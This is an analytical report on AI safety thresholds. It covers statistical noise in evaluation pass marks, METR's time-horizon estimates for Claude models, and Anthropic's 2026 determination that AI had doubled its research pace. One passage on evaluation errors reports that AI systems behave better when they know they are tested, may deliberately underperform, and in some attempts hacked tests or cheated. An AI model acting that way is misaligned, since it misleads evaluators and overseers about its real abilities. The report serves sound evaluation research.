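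Large developers may cross the cutoffs despite the added duties. Regnier said many models had probably already passed the EU's threshold. Ball himself notes that the largest companies already test their models, so the law adds less to their costs than you would expect from its list of duties. Nvidia had far more at stake because the export rules could shut its chips out of an entire market.

Some AI companies may still steer around cutoffs, since a payroll tax increase of only 2.5 percentage points at the Finnish notch held back nearly a fifth of the firms that were about to cross. Steering is most likely among developers that are already close to a cutoff and would face a large jump in duties. These include open-source developers near 10^25 FLOP, who would lose their exemptions, and companies that modify another developer's model using nearly a third of its original training compute. California's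 $500 million revenue cutoff most resembles the Finnish one, because a company approaches it over several years and can slow its growth along the way.

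## How easily does noise carry a test score across a pass mark?

Even a company that tests its models honestly can get a wrong result by chance. Chance matters most when the company has set a pass mark (a test score that triggers a safety decision), because one or two tasks can then change the decision.

AI companies have published few such pass marks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, defined as a 50% success rate on a short list of tasks. Anthropic dropped that rule in 2024 when it rewrote the policy around capability thresholds described in words.

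xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a numeric limit in its risk management framework of August 2025. A model had to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that first finds out what a model believes and then checks whether it says something else under pressure. That November, xAI reported a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode.

### Forty tasks or four hundred

Suppose a model can do 45% of the tasks a tester might set, and the pass mark is 50%. On a test of n randomly chosen tasks, the number it completes has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.45 × 0.55). With 40 tasks, it completes 18 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so it often reaches the 20 it needs. With 400 tasks, it completes 180 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it rarely reaches the 200 it needs.

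| True success rate | Chance of scoring 50% or more on 40 tasks | On 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 45% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 48% | 46% | 23% |
| 55% | 79% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | Over 99.99% |

The larger test rarely misclassifies the model at 45%, but it still misclassifies the model at 48% almost a quarter of the time. Some models will be too close to the pass mark to classify reliably, however many tasks a tester uses. Grok 4.1 may have been one such model. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true dishonesty rate of 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time.

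Repeated testing makes errors more likely if one result decides the outcome. Over five independent tests of 40 tasks each, a model with a true rate of 45% will reach the 50% pass mark at least once about 85% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% will fall below it at least once about 70% of the time. If the tester pools the five tests into one test of 200 tasks, the model at 45% has only a 9% chance of reaching the pass mark. A company can also use a guard band, a margin between the pass mark and the score at which it acts.

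Giving the model more attempts at the same tasks reduces noise in the score less than adding new tasks does. METR, whose figures the AI Futures Project used, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a 40-task test draws from tasks like these, and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, the standard error of the score is 7.9 percentage points with one attempt per task. With unlimited attempts it is still 6.5 points, because most of the random variation comes from which tasks the tester chose.

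Some testers avoid pass marks. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR used the results as evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

### One model, two time horizons

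METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at the stated rate on tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and it usually finishes those tasks several times faster than the expert.

METR (2026) explains the calculation in a note on its modelling assumptions. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and estimates the times for others. It then has each model attempt every task several times, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve of the form

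p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.6, and the remaining values in this table follow from the formula.

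| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 60% | 6 hours |
| 70% | 2.9 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |

A company that promised to act when a model's horizon reached eight hours would therefore have to specify whether it meant the 50% or the 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months and the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, the promise would take effect about 13 months later under the 80% horizon.

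Even the direction of recent progress can depend on the success rate used. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this earlier model set a record at 50%, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the speed of the trend, passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. METR's own reanalysis somewhat supports this, since most of the alternative methods METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% ones.

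Different risks call for different success rates. Another reader of the post pointed out that people need a higher rate when failure has serious consequences or when they cannot easily tell whether the work is right. A criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software can run a model many times and needs only one success, so even the 50% horizon may understate the danger. A company that wants to let a model run its servers unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

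### Errors that more tasks do not cure

The binomial calculation assumes that the test measures the right thing and that only the choice of tasks is random. If a test is biased, adding tasks can make a wrong result more likely. Suppose a model could do 55% of tasks with good tools but does 45% with the poor ones the tester provides. A 40-task test with the poor tools will wrongly put the model below a 50% pass mark 68% of the time, and a 400-task test will do so more than 97% of the time.

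METR tries to avoid this by choosing a model's tools and making adjustments on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These precautions may not help if a model deliberately does badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better because of it, and warns that capable models may also hold back their performance.

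Cheating can push scores in the other direction. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR says that in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, the model had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. METR's staff therefore review suspicious attempts and correct the scores. Automatic marking alone would have counted some of that cheating as ability.

A test is contaminated when a model has seen its tasks or answers in training. About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the change came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Contamination would explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. METR suspects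 instead that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task, which involves making a program or model perform as well as possible. If so, METR was right to count those tasks, but the result still depended heavily on having five of them in the suite.

The fitted curve also introduces errors. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which the formula treats as almost impossible for a strong model. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. If a company set a cutoff at a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a model could fall below it by making fewer mistakes on easy tasks.

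The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher has to guess its length, and the margin is a factor of four. The longest time estimates are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if somebody overestimated it.

METR's different estimates of the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 show how much these choices matter.

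| Method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| After METR corrected a mistake in fitting the curve | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

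With an eight-hour cutoff, half of these estimates would trigger the company's duty and half would not, although they all describe the same model. METR stresses that its adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain.

However, none of the six methods would put Opus 4.6 below a cutoff of two hours. Errors also matter less for the date when AI reaches a cutoff than for the classification of a single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of crossing by about five months. An error of that size would be tolerable for a government planning for the next decade, but not for a company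 deciding whether to release a model next week.

Equal distances from a cutoff may not mean equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in measuring ability can produce a large error in the horizon, so a cutoff of 10 minutes would be especially sensitive to noise.

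### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that their scores no longer show which is better. METR's suite was close to that point by early 2026. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's 50% horizon was estimated at 12 hours, but with so few hard tasks left, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

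In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test could not establish whether Mythos Preview was above or below a cutoff of 10, 20 or 40 hours. It might still show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, even though their intervals overlap, because both models attempted the same tasks and a tester can compare their results task by task.

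Adding longer tasks narrows the intervals for a while. When METR first tested Opus 4.5, the upper end of the model's interval was above 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little data. By October 2026, after METR had enlarged the suite and corrected its curve, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed an estimate of 4.9 hours, almost the same as before, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged suite, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier intervals. But by then, newer models were already becoming too capable for the longer tasks to measure well.

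METR replaced part of the test again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, because paying experts to spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive. The suite also has too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

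Models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A company that set a pass mark on programming tasks alone could therefore conclude that a model was ready to take over AI research even though the model still could not choose what to study.

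The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on AI performance on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR had seen a similar pattern in its first set of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which more closely resembled real programming work.

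Naam's comparison may overstate the gap because some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. Still, OpenAI says its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Adding more tasks of the original kind would make a score more precise without closing this gap.

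### Jumps from all-or-nothing scoring

METR and many other testers mark each attempt at a task as a pass or a fail, which can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and the tester gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% accuracy per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. If the tester gave credit for each step, the model's score would rise by only nine percentage points.

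All-or-nothing scoring also makes a pass or fail result more sensitive to small changes in skill. A model needs about 93.3% accuracy per step to complete half of these ten-step tasks. At 93% it completes 48% of them and at 94% it completes 54%, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy per step can carry it across a 50% pass mark.

Researchers argued about such jumps in the early 2020s. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was one of their examples. Some people took this as a warning that a slightly larger model might suddenly acquire a dangerous ability.

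The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Under the usual scoring, an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit earned nothing, the same as a wild guess. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's progress looked much smoother. They also made the abilities of image-processing models appear to jump by scoring them more harshly.

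Wei answered that partial credit is sometimes the wrong measure. The sum of 15 and 23 is 38, and someone who needs it is not much better off with 37. Similarly, in some dangerous tasks, partial success does no harm. An intruder who gets through nine of a bank's ten defences still steals nothing. If the harm depends on completing every step, the risk can rise steeply even though the underlying skill rises smoothly.

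A developer can still anticipate a steep rise in risk by measuring accuracy at each step, which shows when the model is approaching the steep part of the curve. Progress on METR's test-design task was similarly visible in November, when the number of useful designs was still zero. Faisal reports that the best model's work was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

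The ten-step example also exaggerates how fragile most models are. Real steps are not independent, because a model can notice a mistake and fix it. If every minute of a task carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. METR estimates it at 70 minutes. The model's success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than the example implies, partly because some short tasks are hard for it and some long ones are easy. On a varied set of tasks, scores tend to rise gradually even when each task is all-or-nothing.

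Cotra describes how longer horizons might still produce a real jump. People usually split months-long projects into smaller tasks. If AI systems could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some could divide up the work while others did the parts, and together they might handle projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects, and then a modest increase in horizon would bring a much larger increase in what AI could do.

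## Did Anthropic reach its cutoff of doubled AI progress in 2026?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold of AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In August it had put the speed-up at less than 2x. METR later calculated from the company's private figures that one indicator had implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

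The threshold comes from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic fears that if AI takes over AI research, progress could become so fast that other dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons, would arrive in quick succession. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. Replacement still looked distant in 2026. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

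### What had to double

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic described the faster pace in terms of AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it meant the rate of capability improvement, and that version 3.1, in April, clarified this without significantly changing the policy's substance.

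The two readings differ widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much training compute each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of this progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Algorithmic progress therefore has to triple for overall progress to double.

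Researchers have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to go two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' work and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, so that doubling only the work multiplies progress by the square root of 2. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that researchers would need a tenfold speed-up in late 2026.

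If Anthropic had meant productivity, it would probably have passed the cutoff months earlier. It had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate the gain in researchers' effective output, assuming that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old. The gain was more than a factor of 2 in every model he tried (Kwa 2026), though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Which meaning Anthropic intended therefore mattered much more than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

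Progress in capabilities is a better measure for this purpose than researchers' productivity, because the policy is about dangers arriving too fast, and researchers can work faster for a while before their models improve faster. Because of that delay, though, a rise in productivity would give an earlier warning.

### A changing baseline

The April version also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research, rather than with the rate in 2018–2024. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. A doubling that came only from more staff or compute would not count.

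In July, Anthropic revised its policy to also compare the pace with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This guards against an unusually slow baseline, which could make ordinary progress look like a doubling. If the pace has to be double both rates, the July wording can only have made the threshold harder to meet.

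### From a staff survey to 1.97

Anthropic's early evidence was weak. On February 10, while an older version of the policy was in force, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that version's threshold for automated research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was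 very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

By August, Anthropic was estimating the acceleration itself. It wrote in its public risk report that leading indicators, which show a change before finished models do, pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also called it plausible that it had exceeded 2 overall.

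METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 15, the date the report covered. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, even though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

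The gap between 1.97 and 2 corresponds to very little time. If the factor had risen steadily from 1.5 to 2 over a year, the last 0.03 would have taken about three weeks.

### The index behind the November estimate

METR then did a much larger study from August 12 to October 29, in which its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, but did not ask to try unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

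The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so people can compare models over time even as developers replace easy tests with harder ones. METR fitted one straight line to the scores of Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores of later models, and took the ratio of the slopes as the acceleration.

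| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. A ratio of slopes also depends on whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom, which can't be determined from benchmark results alone. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. The policy also doesn't mention AECI. Its example uses training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which would give the same answer only if each point on the index required the same percentage increase in the two combined.

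Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the low estimate when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

### Why unreleased models moved the figure

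Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. He says that based on public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, and then kept improving at the old pace.

Later models help distinguish a faster trend from a one-off jump. On METR's graph, the newer line rises by about 29 points a year, so the older one must have risen by about 15. A single jump of 14 points followed by the old pace would also add 29 points in the first year. The two would differ only after that, when the faster trend would keep adding 29 points a year and the old pace would add about 15. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, which gave METR later data points than outsiders had.

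These points don't rule out a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend, and found a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the new trend ten weeks after an early Mythos version, to give researchers time to benefit from it, gave a ratio of 1.69. The user suspects the factor is now about 2 but was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026, and warns that the whole pattern might be noise.

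### The chance that the factor was above 2

METR's range gives a rough probability if we assume that the logarithm of the true factor follows a normal distribution and that the range, from 1.3 to 3, covers 95% of the probability. METR did not state the 95% figure. In the table, the distribution's centre varies while its width stays fixed.

| Central estimate | Chance that the true factor is above 2 |
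|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 5% |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate from the index) | 40% |
| 1.97 (METR's calculation from the private August report) | 47% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.1 | 59% |

If the range covered only 80% of the probability, a central estimate of 1.9 would mean a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. An estimate close to METR's therefore means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. Raising the central estimate from 1.97 to 2 adds only three percentage points to that chance, though it changes the answer from "below" to "at the cutoff". METR would have had to make its error almost 30 times smaller to tell 1.97 from 2 with 95% confidence.

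A cutoff of 1.5 would have been easier to apply, because with a central estimate of 1.9, the same distribution gives an 87% chance that the true factor was above 1.5. But Anthropic would then probably have faced the same uncertainty earlier in the year, when progress may have been slower.

### How much was due to AI?

The policy also requires a plausible link between the acceleration and automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

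Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this extra compute explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut this argument. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause.

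Another critic, nostalgebraist (2024), proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year and still active. The critic points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same improvement in training arriving a year later. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 but conflicts with its view that AI was the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for METR's October view, so outsiders cannot judge which is right.

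The policy's wording may be loose enough to fit all these views, because it only requires automation to be a plausible and substantial cause. A 45% share could well count as substantial.

AI's share of the increase matters much more if one takes the April baseline literally and asks how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI's help. Suppose the measured factor is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. For AI's multiplier to reach 2, the measured factor would have to be almost 2.7. If AI accounted for only half of any increase, its multiplier would stay below 2 however fast progress became. On this reading, the separate condition about automation would add little, which suggests that Anthropic had a simpler comparison with past trends in mind.

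On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, because METR had found that progress had about doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it remained so fast. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her conclusion is reasonable if the policy accepts an estimate of "about twice", but METR's estimate is too uncertain to show that progress at least doubled, if the policy requires that.

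### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic warned in its original listing document, filed on October 26, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment and its review of the August report on November 5.

On November 9, Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the next day's filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

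As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether the current factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark trends show the results of past research, and it takes several models to distinguish a new trend from a one-time jump. If Anthropic had waited a full year to confirm a doubled pace, it would have made two years' worth of progress before responding under its policy. The case for expecting more acceleration was also fairly strong. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

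Nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but redactions prevented it from describing them. The April text also does not specify how confident Anthropic must be to "expect" a doubling.

### What the crossing brought

For a threshold that Anthropic linked to threats to international security, the immediate consequences were modest. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this level of automation:

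- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the most capable attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws;
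- report on all of this publicly, with a review by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic had already started some of this work. In April, seven months before it declared the threshold met, it announced that it had launched the planned security projects. Under the policy, the targets in Anthropic's safety roadmap are public goals and "not hard commitments". After the November determination, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

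The policy's strictest demands appear only in its recommendations for the whole industry. These say that a developer at the threshold should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Crossing the cutoff therefore added only a little to Anthropic's own obligations, much less than crossing 10^25 FLOP adds to a developer's obligations in the EU.

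### Distraction or useful pressure?

One view is that the cutoff drew attention away from the trend. In August, Anthropic had a better estimate of the factor but told the public only that it was below 2, which would have been equally true at 1.2 or 1.97. Two years of progress at Anthropic's former pace would take 20 months at a factor of 1.2, but just over 12 months at 1.97.

The later debate also supports this view. The forecasters who changed their expectations in November did so because of the estimated speed-up and its apparent cause. They would have had the same reason if Anthropic had never set a cutoff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) likewise led with the estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

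The other view is that the cutoff was useful because applying it required measurement. In February, Anthropic defended its position with a staff survey. By August it had a central estimate, and METR could check it against a stated number and object that the public wording was misleading. Without the factor of 2 in the policy, Anthropic could have said that AI was making its research "significantly faster", and critics would have had little to test. The threshold also gave the company something specific to disclose to investors.

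The cutoff was only one reason for these disclosures. The policy requires risk reports whether or not Anthropic has crossed any threshold, and companies preparing to sell shares must describe important risks anyway. Anthropic also agreed to give METR far more access than a yes-or-no answer would have required. METR's staff might well have wanted to know how fast Anthropic was accelerating even if the policy had contained no number.

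Most of the harm came from reporting only which side of the cutoff Anthropic was on, and the company could have avoided it without changing the cutoff. In August, it could have said that the factor was about 2 and given a range and an estimate of AI's share. Readers would then have known how close the company was to the cutoff and how uncertain that judgement was. Anthropic can still publish such figures for the forecast behind its November determination. A doubled pace would mean gains of at least 30 points a year on the scale of METR's graph, so the scores of Anthropic's models in 2027 will provide a partial test.

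## Why draw a red line at a number, and does it hold?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its doubled-progress threshold, it did not have to stop anything. It might have had to a year earlier, because until February 2026 its policy implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. That promise was a red line, meaning a condition under which an actor has said it will stop, or an act that a rule forbids.

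A red line creates the sharpest cliff effect, because it allows an activity on one side and forbids it on the other. Its defenders mostly accept this, and argue that under a more gradual limit people would move little by little toward what the line is meant to prevent.

### The case for a sharp line

Much of the case for drawing a red line at a number comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's books on bargaining and war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Noon was no better than 12:20, but everyone could expect everyone else to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

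Rivals can use a focal point to settle on a limit even if they disagree about the best one. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling considered why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. "No gas" was simple enough for both sides to adopt without negotiating.

A sharp line can also protect people from their own later judgement. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, because he knew he would want to steer towards them once he did. An AI company can likewise set its stopping point before a rival's new model or a large investment makes stopping painful.

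Lines may also keep a limit from being eroded in small steps. Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth a quarrel. If the rule is that he must stay dry, his parent can object as soon as his feet get wet.

These arguments all hold even if a neighbouring number would have worked as well or better. But they depend on people being able to see when somebody crosses the line. The parent has to be watching, and rivals who cannot observe each other's gas shells have no reason to trust each other to keep to "no gas". In AI, developers often keep their training compute secret, and experts disagree about what a model can do even after testing it.

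### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

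Anthropic moved the line in steps, much as Schelling's child moved into the water. The policy always had an exception. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed all the language about pausing, which had never forced Anthropic to pause.

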